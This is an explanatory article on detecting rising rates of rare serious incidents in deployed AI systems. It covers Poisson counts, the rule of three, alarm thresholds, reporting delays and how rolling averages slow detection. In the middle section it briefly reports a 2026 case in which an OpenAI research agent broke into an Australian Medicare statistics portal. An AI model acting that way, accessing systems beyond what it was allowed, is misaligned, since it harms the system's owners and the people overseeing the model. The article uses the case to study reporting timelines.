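# Detecting a rising rate of rare serious incidents in deployed AI systems, and the delay that smoothing adds

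## What it takes to notice that a rare failure is becoming more common

Incident monitoring means counting a technology's harmful failures in use and watching whether they become more frequent. Regulators and operators have long done this for aircraft, reactors and medicines. The practice is newer for artificial intelligence, where systems range from chatbots and driving software to agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A *serious incident* is an event in which a deployed AI system causes severe harm, as defined in advance by the body that counts such events. These failures matter most but are also the rarest, and a well-run system may produce only a few a year.

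The *incident rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as miles driven, conversations, or hours of agent work. If use is constant, incidents per month is an adequate measure. The purpose of monitoring is to detect a rise above the *baseline rate*, which is the rate before any change. The moment the underlying rate changes is the *change point*. Monitors can't observe it directly and have to infer it from a handful of dated incidents, which bunch together and thin out by chance even when the rate is constant. They need to distinguish a real rise from chance bunching early enough that someone can still withdraw an update or restrict a feature before most of the harm has happened.

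The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A 55% rise in numbers that large is probably not due to chance, and wider use and closer press attention are better explanations. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely AI is deployed and how often its use causes harm. They find no agreement on how to compare AI incident data over time. The operator of a single system may know exactly how much people use it, but still have so few incidents that chance affects the count more than anything else does.

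### An example system and the Poisson model

A hypothetical AI system is in constant use and averages 0.5 serious incidents a month. At some unknown time, the rate triples to 1.5 a month. The operator will tolerate one false alarm in 120 months, because each alarm triggers an investigation and may lead to a suspension of the service. After the rate triples, each month brings an average of one extra serious incident, so the expected number of extra incidents equals the number of months until the fault is fixed.

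The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If m is the expected number of incidents in a period, the probability of exactly n incidents is

P(n) = e^(-m) m^n / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (0! counts as 1). The formula describes a very large number of uses, each with the same tiny chance of an incident and none affecting another. Five million conversations a month, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious incident, give m = 0.5.

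The model assumes that the rate stays constant within the period and that incidents happen independently, one at a time. If a single faulty update causes several incidents, they are not independent, and the counts vary more than the formula predicts (overdispersion). The example also treats the baseline as known, which makes detection look easier than it is, because a real operator has to estimate the baseline from the same sparse record.

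Drug-safety analysts already reason this way. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how to calculate the probability that the observed number of cases arose by chance, given the background rate of the condition and the extent of exposure to the drug. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution when exposure is measured in patient-years. The paper suggests repeating it with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases.

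For the example system at baseline, a three-month period has m = 1.5 and a 22% chance (e^(-1.5)) of no incidents. A month has a 1.4% chance of three or more incidents, so one occurs about every six years even if the underlying rate stays constant. The average year has six incidents, but about one year in twelve has ten or more by chance, so a yearly count two thirds above average may not mean that the rate has risen.

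Chance can also hide a real rise. After the tripling, a single month has m = 1.5, so 22% of months still pass without an incident. The probability of exactly three incidents in a quarter is 12.6% at the baseline rate and 16.9% at the tripled rate, so observing three gives little reason to favor one rate over the other.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

A system can go a long time without an incident and still be unsafe. If n uses produce no incident, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of an incident per use is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* for clinicians in 1983.

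If each use carries a risk p, the probability that n independent uses all pass without incident is (1 - p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest risk at which a record with no incidents would still occur one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3, the answer is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that even at n = 20, 3/n gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

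Eypasch and colleagues then applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. But the upper limits for such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. The researchers thought it premature, even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such study.

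When a system is used at scale, even a low upper limit on risk can allow many incidents. If a developer tests a system on a million conversations and sees no serious incident, the rule gives an upper limit of three incidents per million conversations. At five million conversations a month, there could be up to 15 serious incidents a month, thirty times the baseline of the example system. The rule also applies to time, so t months without an incident give an upper limit of 3/t incidents a month. The operator would need six months without an incident to bring the limit down to 0.5 a month, the rate the system already has. At that rate, only 5% of six-month periods would pass without an incident.

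These limits hold only if someone would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, tells readers of a "no events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule also assumes that the risk is constant across all n uses, so ten million uses without an incident before a change point put no limit on the risk after it.

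The opposite objection is that the rule of three is too pessimistic, because it gives a worst case, which is a poor comparison for an ordinary estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that had two misplaced feeding tubes in about 500 insertions, a risk of 0.004. After it introduced an X-ray check, it had no complications in 125 insertions. The rule of three puts the new risk at no more than 0.024, six times the old figure, so it gives no sign of improvement. Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when there have been no events in n trials. This gives 0.0032, which they read as a reduction in risk.

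Their complaint about mixing worst cases with best estimates is fair, but the reduction is not well established. At the old risk of 0.004, the chance of 125 insertions without a complication was already 61%. The example system at baseline has the same chance of getting through any one month without an incident, and one such month would not show that it had become safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead proposes stating openly what is known from other sources, combining it with the data, and using the whole range of uncertainty in the decision. Outside knowledge about a new AI system is often limited, and when it is, the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

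### False alarms and detection delay

A monitoring rule determines when the record triggers an alarm. Two averages measure its performance. The *false-alarm interval* is the average time between alarms when the rate has not changed, which statisticians call the in-control average run length or the average run length to false alarm. The *detection delay* is the average time from the change point to the alarm.

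An operator could eliminate detection delay by declaring a rise every morning, or eliminate false alarms by never declaring one. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) describes the problem as a trade-off between the two. Being too eager to detect a change makes the monitor "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms lengthens the delay.

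The Poisson formula shows how steep the tradeoff is for the example system. One crude rule checks each calendar month separately and raises an alarm when that month's count reaches a fixed number. The delays below run from a change at the start of a month to the end of the month that triggers the alarm.

| Incidents in one month that trigger an alarm | False-alarm interval | Average detection delay after the rate triples |
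|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 11 months | 2.3 months |
| 3 or more | 70 months | 5.2 months |
| 4 or more | 571 months | 15.2 months |

The operator's limit of one false alarm in 120 months falls between the last two rows. A trigger of three gives false alarms too often, while a trigger of four gives one in nearly 48 years but has a delay of 15 months, which means about 15 extra serious incidents. The rule is crude because it counts each month separately, so two incidents in March and two in April do not trigger an alarm. Methods that combine evidence across months do better, although for any given false-alarm interval, no method can reduce the average delay below a certain minimum.

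Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the same trade-off between speed and false alarms when data is plentiful. They simulated a stream of measurements whose mean shifted at the 500th observation by too little to see by eye. A method that accumulates evidence detected the shift 60 observations later. Halving the alarm threshold would have caught it much sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112. They note that 60 observations take two months if they arrive daily and one second if they arrive sixty times a second. Monitoring rare incidents is at the slow end of that scale, since even at the tripled rate the example system produces one incident every 20 days on average.

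A false alarm can come well before the end of a 120-month false-alarm interval. If the chance of a false alarm is the same each month, the probability of at least one is about 10% within the first year and 63% within ten years. An operator should not dismiss an alarm in the first year on the grounds that none was due yet.

### Watching as the data arrive, and looking back

Everything above concerns detecting a change as the data arrive, which statisticians call online or sequential detection. Retrospective (or offline) detection uses a complete series to determine whether and where a change occurred. Xie and colleagues distinguish the two, and the difference matters to anyone who reads an incident chart.

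A rise in the incident rate is much easier to see in hindsight than when there is still time to act on it. The example system has about 12 serious incidents in two years at its baseline rate and about 36 in the two years after the rate triples, a difference hardly anyone would miss on a chart. But two months after the change, the operator has seen perhaps three incidents, where the baseline average is one. Even if the rate had not changed, three or more incidents would occur in 8% of two-month periods.

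Online monitoring is harder still because the test is repeated. An analyst looking back at past data may run one test and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Someone who applied the same standard to a new count every month would raise a false alarm every 20 months on average. That is six in ten years, whereas the operator of the example system tolerates one.

### Where the time goes

The delays in the table assume that each incident enters the count as soon as it happens. In practice, someone first has to notice the incident and report it to whoever keeps the count. The counting body then summarises the reports, usually by month or quarter, and tests the summary for a change. Together these steps make up the detection delay, and after the alarm people still have to decide what to do.

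Detecting incidents can depend on people, even when systems are constantly monitored. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper adds that a provider may not see harm spread thinly over many users, and then learns of it only if those affected complain.

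A case from 2026 puts dates on several of these steps. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal research model and not a deployed product, so the case bears only on timing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

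- The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs.
- The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, after another 29 days.
- Agency staff found the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

That is 88 days from event to confirmation, and nearly all of them passed before the agency had anything to examine. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that staff checked the inbox only once a day, but that delay was tiny compared with the others. If every serious incident in the example system took 88 days to reach the count, about four more would have happened by the time the first one after the change point was counted, and no statistical method could shorten that delay.

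Summarising incidents by period adds another delay, which averages half a month for monthly totals and a month and a half for quarterly totals. Averaging over several periods adds more. It then takes time to gather enough evidence for a test to detect a rise, and this is the delay that the choice of method can shorten.

How long a decision takes depends on how much certainty the decision-makers demand. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, describe governments as choosing between acting on limited information and waiting for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm. The operator of the example system faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the rise is real, and the operator waits one more month after the alarm to see whether the count falls back. On average, the wait leads to one additional serious incident,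 and there is still a 22% chance that the month passes quietly and reassures everyone.

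## Counting incidents and relating them to use

Before testing for a rise, analysts have to decide what counts as an incident, how severe it must be, which date to give it and how much use to compare the count with. A mistake in any of these decisions can create a false rise or hide a real one, and no later test will correct it.

### Defining the event and its severity

If staff decide case by case whether an event was serious, their standard will drift, and after a bad month they are likely to look harder and count more events. A definition written in advance avoids this by stating which harms count, how severe they must be, and how the AI system must have contributed to them.

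Two public collections show how much the rules for counting incidents matter. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who submit mostly news articles, which human editors check. It counts both alleged harms and near harms as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to classify news stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The collections draw on overlapping news coverage, so much of the sixfold gap in incidents must come from how they collect and count them.

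An operator also needs a rule for what to count as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, with one harm each, and twelve for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total. Nearly all of the increase in harms came from two entries that described general patterns across many users. An operator can avoid such jumps by counting each event once and recording separately how many people it harmed.

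Severity ratings made for another purpose can mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weighted 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents by an existing four-grade severity rating. The rating put 72 in the two lowest grades and none in the highest, although people had died in a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in 2018. The researchers suspect that it measures impact on national security or society rather than physical injury. An operator who used that scale to define serious incidents could leave out deaths.

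### A count is not a rate

Suppose the example system has six serious incidents in one year and nine in the next, while its use grows by 60%. The count has risen by 50%, but the rate per use has fallen by about 6% (1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.94). By this estimate, each use has become slightly safer, even though more people have been harmed. The estimate is very rough because there are so few incidents. A 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from about 0.3 to 3.2.

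The Poisson model from the previous section can account for changing use. The expected number of incidents in a period, m, is then the baseline rate times that period's exposure. The example system has 0.5 incidents a month at five million conversations a month, or 0.1 per million. A month with eight million conversations should therefore produce 0.8 incidents on average, so the monitor compares that month's count with 0.8 instead of 0.5.

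This only works if the measure of exposure counts opportunities for the harm in question. Suppose the 60% growth in the example came entirely from people who use the system to write code, while all the incidents involve medical advice, which people seek as often as before. The rate per medical conversation has then risen by 50%, but the growth in coding hides this rise in the overall rate. The unit of exposure also matters, because an agent that works for eight hours on one task has more chances to cause harm than one that finishes in ten minutes. Incidents per task will therefore rise as tasks get longer, even if the risk per hour stays the same.

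Mengesha and colleagues propose a question format, SORT, that requires the analyst to state these choices. The format is "Among S that O, how many R per T?", where the letters stand for subject (whoever or whatever is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. For example, they ask how many incidents involving injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

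The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and grades the evidence for each.

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Industry mileage figures, with gaps filled by interpolation |
| 3 | A plausible range from domain experts | A harm with no usable public figures |
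| 4 | No estimate: the analyst abstains | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Confidence in an incident rate depends on the weaker of two grades, one for the incident count and one for the measure of use. For autonomous vehicles, federal crash reports gave a tier 1 count of 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold increase. Mileage, a tier 2 estimate, rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles, a drop of about 42%.

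The 2025 mileage is the least certain figure, because Mengesha and colleagues scaled it up from figures published by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. They had two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average. Using 68% alone would give about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. That is still below the 2024 rate, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

Their chatbot estimate is less reliable. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with 2.4 million and 4 million harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses therefore falls from 60% to about 33%. But they calculated the harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate derived from OpenAI's published tests, which they applied to every company's chatbots. The fall comes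 from OpenAI's test results, so it is not independent evidence that chatbots responded harmfully less often.

They abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. Recorded data breaches fell from 117 to 50 at firms known to be large but rose by 40% across the sector, and no source gave the number of attempted attacks. Abstaining is useful here because a reader might otherwise take the fall at large firms as good news.

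SORT is better suited to setting up a monitor than to raising an alarm. Its published examples compare one year with the next, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the method cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period. An operator can keep the question format and shorten the timeframe. It can measure exposure from its own logs, but these miss much of the harm, which happens after the user has left the system.

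### What public incident databases can show

Outside analysts usually have to start from news reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's route into a public database as a series of six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The losses compound, so if each filter let through 70% of cases, the database would hold only about 12% of them.

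The filters also let some kinds of harm through more readily than others. They are likely to let through a chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking user in the United States, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly disadvantages certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. A trend analysis on the AI Incident Database's site accordingly lists incomplete counts among its limitations.

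One way to correct a news-based count is to divide it by the amount of AI news. In a presentation of its monitor's data, the OECD reports that the number of AI incidents is rising, while the ratio of incidents to all detected AI-related events is stable. An "event" is a cluster of news articles about the same occurrence. This finding is consistent with wider coverage explaining much of the rise in the count.

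A stable share of incidents among AI-related events does not show that the rate of harm per use is stable. The OECD says its monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day, of which around ten are incidents or hazards. If harmful incidents doubled at constant use, while coverage of AI investment and new products doubled the total number of events, the share would still be 1%, or 20 in 2,000. The share could also rise with no increase in harm if journalists covered fewer product launches. And a worldwide average across all AI systems would hardly change if one system's rate tripled.

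The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has a similar limitation. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' shares of coverage rise while others' fall. The shares add up to 100%, so a surge of stories on one theme lowers the share of the others even if the harm they describe is unchanged.

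Better figures would have to come from the companies that hold them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers pool public reports with their policyholders' private data in a shared incident database. It also proposes that insurers work with providers of the underlying models to track how much each policyholder uses AI, which would supply the usage figures that news reports lack.

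### Press reports compared with mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case in which a count based on press reports can be checked against a more complete one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, and penalises companies that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the 75 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. The database recorded no incidents in 57% of those 128 months.

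In the months that both sources cover, the database recorded zero to four incidents a month, and California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late press coverage does not explain the mismatch, because the correlation reached only 0.199 with a two-month lag, and no lag of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

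They then sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The sorting rule looks at how high the month's count is and whether the count has been rising. The two series landed in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

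A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Observed agreement was 15.3% and chance agreement was 9.7%, so kappa was (0.153 - 0.097) / (1 - 0.097) = 0.062. The researchers could infer almost nothing from the press-based series about which phase the mandatory reports would show.

Part of that result follows from the test's design. The press-based series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rule assigned all of these to "no evidenced occurrence". California had collisions in every month, so none of the 46 could match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is still weak agreement, but the low kappa mainly reflects how often the press-based count was zero, as is usual for records of rare incidents.

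The researchers also ran an algorithm that divides a series into segments with different averages. It found five change points in the California data and three in the press-based data. Only two, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both. The press-based data showed no change in April 2020, December 2021 or August 2023, which the researchers link to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company. All the dates fall at multiples of five months from January 2019, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month. With 14 possible dates, randomly chosen sets of five and three dates would share at least two about a quarter of the time, so even the two matches may be luck.

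The clearest example is Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the average in the press-based data rose slightly over the next six months because the suspension attracted coverage.

The comparison may understate the reliability of the press-based count for two reasons. First, the sources cover different events. The press-based set includes driver-assistance cases involving Tesla cars, incidents outside California, and a case in which the Waze navigation app directed drivers towards a wildfire. Second, the length of the overlap is unclear, because the paper gives it as 85 months but dates it from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months. With 85 months, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.33, which would still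 be too weak to use the press-based count as an early warning.

For the 48 months with mileage data, the researchers also calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, from 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles. The rate declined over time while the raw count stayed flat, which they take as a sign that the count is driven by growing deployment rather than growing risk. However, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone. The result illustrates why exposure matters but does not establish that the vehicles became safer.

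### Whether experts can fill the gap

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure applied to press reports is sufficient, and that people who know the field should make the judgement. In their example, an expert would first remove the Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising, and would notice that nearly all the rest happened in California. The expert would then assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and therefore that the number of incidents mainly depends on the number of miles driven. The incident reports show when deployment changed. Waymo's first incident was in February 2016, and Cruise had arrived by June 2022 and left in October 2023. The researchers say these events explain two of the most important change points in their data.

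The demonstration is plausible but does not test expert judgement, because the paper reports no panel of experts and the researchers had the California data when they did the reasoning. A fair test would give experts only the press reports, ask them to classify each month, and calculate kappa for their answers as the researchers did for the automatic rule.

The assumption about safety is a bigger problem for detecting a rising incident rate, because an expert who assumes that risk per mile does not get worse will attribute any increase in incidents to more driving. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Experts can therefore help to reconstruct missing exposure figures and explain odd entries, but whether each use has become more dangerous has to be judged from the data.

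### Dating incidents and allowing for late reports

Every incident has at least two dates, when it happened and when it entered the record. A monitor should use the date of occurrence, because that is when the system failed. The choice can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated autonomous-vehicle incidents by report, the numbers appeared to decline. When they dated them by occurrence, the expected number rose by about 44% for every 37 months. (Neither is a rate, since the fleet grew roughly a hundredfold over the period.)

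When incidents are counted by the date they occurred, the counts for recent months are always incomplete because some incidents have not yet been reported. Nowcasting estimates the full count from the reports received so far and past reporting delays.

Abraham and colleagues describe the delay with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Most delays are short, but a few are very long. For autonomous vehicles, the fitted curve has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59 on the logarithmic scale. The paper does not state the unit, but days are the most plausible, because if the unit were months, the median delay would be about 17 months, far longer than the average of 170 days that the paper reports.

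If the unit is days, the median reporting delay is e^2.84, or about 17 days. The share of incidents reported within t days is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (ln t - 2.84)/2.59, which is 59% for 30 days and 74% for 90 days. About 12% of incidents would still be unreported after a year.

Suppose reports about the example system arrived this slowly. Incidents spread evenly over a month would have had only 15 days on average to be counted by the month's end, so the newest month's count would be less than half complete.

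| Month, viewed at the end of the newest one | Share of incidents reported | Expected count at the baseline rate | Expected count after the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 44% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| One month earlier | 64% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Two months earlier | 71% | 0.36 | 1.07 |

After the rate triples, the newest month shows 0.66 incidents on average. That looks almost normal to an operator used to seeing 0.5 in older, complete months. Over three months, the record would show 2.7 incidents when 4.5 had happened.

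The simplest nowcast divides the reported count by the share of incidents expected to have been reported so far. For the newest month that share is 0.44, so one reported incident gives an estimate of 1/0.44, or about 2.3. This method is correct on average but very erratic for rare events. At the baseline rate, about one newest month in five has a reported incident, and the estimate is then above even the tripled rate of 1.5. After a real tripling, just over half of newest months have no reported incidents yet, so the estimate is zero.

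When a system has few incidents, it is safer to adjust the expected count than the reported count. The operator multiplies the expected count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. At the baseline rate, this gives an expected count of 0.22 for the newest month, and one reported incident still counts as one. The correction keeps late reports from making recent months look falsely quiet, and it adds no unreported incidents. The reporting delay still postpones detection, because the correction cannot supply the information that has not yet arrived.

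Any such correction depends on the delay curve, and the published one is uncertain. That curve implies that only 82% of incidents arrive within six months, yet the paper corrects only the latest six months, on the grounds that 95% of observed delays are shorter than that. The data may also include delays for follow-up articles about incidents already in the database, in which case the first report usually comes sooner than the curve suggests. The model also assumes that severity does not affect the delay. If the press covers deaths within a day, the curve would overcorrect for the most serious incidents.

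Delays also vary greatly between types of incident. The same paper's second case study covers deepfakes and dates a lasting shift to March 2022. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day, and 97.7% were in the database within four months. The researchers still multiplied the newest month's count by up to five, a cap they set to prevent implausible estimates.

An operator therefore needs its own delay curve. It can build one by recording when each incident happened and when it was reported, and by saving a copy of the count every month. Comparing the old copies with the final figures shows how complete each month's count was at the time and whether past nowcasts were accurate.

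### How a change in reporting imitates a trend

A recorded count is the true number of incidents multiplied by the share that someone reports. If that share is constant, it cancels out when the operator compares one period with another, so a partial record can still show a real trend. If the share changes, the count can change even when the true number doesn't. Suppose the example system has 1.5 serious incidents a month but only a third are reported, so the recorded count is 0.5. If the operator adds a prominent "report harm" button that captures all of them, the count rises to 1.5. This looks the same as the tripling that the monitor is meant to detect, although the system has not changed.

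Public attention can raise incident counts even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. Abraham and colleagues found that when Google searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, the AI Incident Database recorded 88% more deepfake incidents, after adjusting for time and the availability of deepfake tools. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.121) and could reflect chance. Causation could also run the other way, since a wave of real incidents makes people search. But an effect of that size would be enough to produce a convincing false trend.

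In November 2024 the OECD replaced the older machine-learning classifier in its incident monitor with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier stories to match. Until it finishes, comparing counts from before and after the change mixes two definitions of an incident. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Coverage of a lawsuit or an anniversary can therefore add to the count without any new harm. A new legal duty to report incidents would also raise counts without any increase in harm.

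Faster reporting can cause a false alarm even when the operator eventually hears of every incident. If a new reporting system means that 88% of the newest month's incidents have been reported instead of 44%, a nowcast that still uses the old delay curve will give twice the true number. Slower reporting hides a rise, for example when the staff who review reports fall behind.

Operators can guard against these errors by logging the date of every change to the definition, the reporting channels and the review process. When a definition changes, staff can classify the same incidents under both versions for several months to measure how much of a jump comes from the new wording. They can also compare severities, because a reporting campaign mostly adds minor cases that people used to ignore, while a death would probably have been counted anyway. If minor reports double and the most severe incidents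 do not increase, better reporting is the more likely explanation. With 0.5 serious incidents a month, however, it may take many months to be sure that the severe ones have stayed level.

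## How rolling averages and other smoothing delay detection

A chart of serious incidents by month is hard to read when most months have none or one. Analysts usually smooth it, most often with a trailing rolling average, which is the mean count over the latest W months, recomputed every month. After a change point, counts from the old, lower rate hold the average down until they leave the window.

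### How far an average lags

Suppose the incident rate steps from r0 to r1 at the start of a month. After k months, k of the W months in the window have the new rate, so the expected average is

r0 + (k/W)(r1 - r0), for k up to W

A W-month rolling average takes W months to reach the new level after the rate changes. Six months after the example system's rate triples from 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a month, its 12-month average is expected to be 1.0.

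If the rate instead rises in a straight line, the average never catches up. The months in a W-month window are 0 to W - 1 months old, so their mean age is (W - 1)/2 months. On a straight line, the average of the rates equals the rate at the average age, so the chart shows the rate from (W - 1)/2 months ago, or 5.5 months ago for a 12-month window. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, gives the lag as (m + 1)/2 for a window of m periods, which is one period longer because he measures from the next period, the one being forecast. The half-month delay from monthly totals adds to this lag.

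A statistics textbook from Macmillan shows the effect on 96 years of lake levels. The 15-year average falls behind whenever the level changes direction, while the 3-year average follows the larger swings. The formula gives lags of seven years and one year, respectively.

The error is larger when the rate grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every four months, as it might if use doubled that fast while the risk per use stayed the same. The rate s months ago was then 2^(-s/4) of the current rate, and its average over the last 12 months is

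(1/12) × (4/ln 2) × (1 - 2^(-3)) ≈ 0.42

The 12-month average therefore matches the true rate from five months earlier, which is 42% of the current rate. When the chart shows two incidents a month, the current rate is nearly five.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) uses all past counts instead of a fixed window. Each month, the analyst multiplies the new count by a weight a, multiplies the previous average by 1 - a, and adds the two. A count that is j months old therefore has weight a(1 - a)^j, and the mean age of the data is (1 - a)/a months. The average lags behind a straight-line rise by the same amount, which is nine months when a = 0.1 and one month when a = 0.5.

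An EWMA with a = 2/(W + 1) can be compared fairly with a trailing average of W months because it has the same lag behind a linear trend and, if the counts are independent, the same random variation. For W = 12, a is 2/13, or about 0.154. The two still respond differently to a sudden jump in the incident rate.

| Months since the rate tripled | Expected 12-month average | Expected EWMA (a = 2/13) |
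|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| 18 | 1.50 | 1.45 |

The EWMA is ahead for the first nine months because it gives the newest counts the most weight. After that it is slightly behind, because old counts lose weight but never drop out entirely. The first nine months matter more to an operator who wants an early alarm.

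All these figures assume complete counts. If late reports leave the newest months short, the smoothed figure is lower still.

### The window and the alarm rule

How long an alarm takes depends on the lag and on how far the average has to rise before someone acts. A common threshold is a *control limit*, a value that the monitored statistic rarely exceeds while the rate stays at its baseline. Many charts set it three standard deviations above the baseline average. A Poisson count with mean m has a standard deviation of √m, so a 12-month total with a mean of six has a limit of 6 + 3√6, or about 13.3. The alarm therefore sounds at 14 incidents in 12 months.

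After the rate triples from 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a month, each new month adds one incident to the expected 12-month total, because it replaces a month at the old rate. Eight months after the change, the expected total therefore reaches 14.

Another common rule, which is simpler, raises an alarm when the rolling average is at least 50% above the baseline. The table compares the two rules. Its last column gives the share of months in which chance alone would set off the 50% rule.

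| Window | Expected total at baseline | Three-standard-deviation rule: alarm count | Months until the expected total reaches it | 50% rule: alarm count | Months until the expected total reaches it | Months at or above the 50% mark by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 6 | never | 3 | 2 | 19% |
| 12 months | 6 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 36 months | 18 | 31 | 13 | 27 | 9 | 3% |
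| 60 months | 30 | 47 | 17 | 45 | 15 | 0.6% |

Changing the detection rule can reduce the delay as much as changing the window. With a 12-month window, the 50% rule detects the increase five months sooner than the three-standard-deviation rule. Cutting the window from 60 months to 36 under the three-standard-deviation rule shortens the delay by less than that. Multi-year averages are common in aviation safety, so windows of three and five years are realistic.

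The 50% rule is fast with a 12-month window because it is lax. Even if the rate stayed at its baseline, a new false alarm would begin about once every 30 months, or four times in ten years, and the operator tolerates only one in that time. Random variation in the average shrinks as the window grows, so the same rule is stricter and slower with a 60-month window.

The three-standard-deviation rule, by contrast, sets the alarm limit too high. With a 12-month window, the example system would have a false alarm about once every 57 years, far less often than the operator requires. An alarm at 12 incidents in 12 months would give a new false episode about every 150 months, which meets the requirement. After the rate rises, the expected total reaches 12 in six months but takes eight to reach the three-standard-deviation limit. Using the higher limit therefore delays detection by two months, during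 which about two extra serious incidents would occur.

The table shows when the *expected* total reaches the alarm count, but the actual total can reach it earlier or later. Eight months after the change, the 12-month total is 14 or more in 54% of cases, and in some others it will have reached 14 earlier and fallen back. The median delay is therefore at most eight months.

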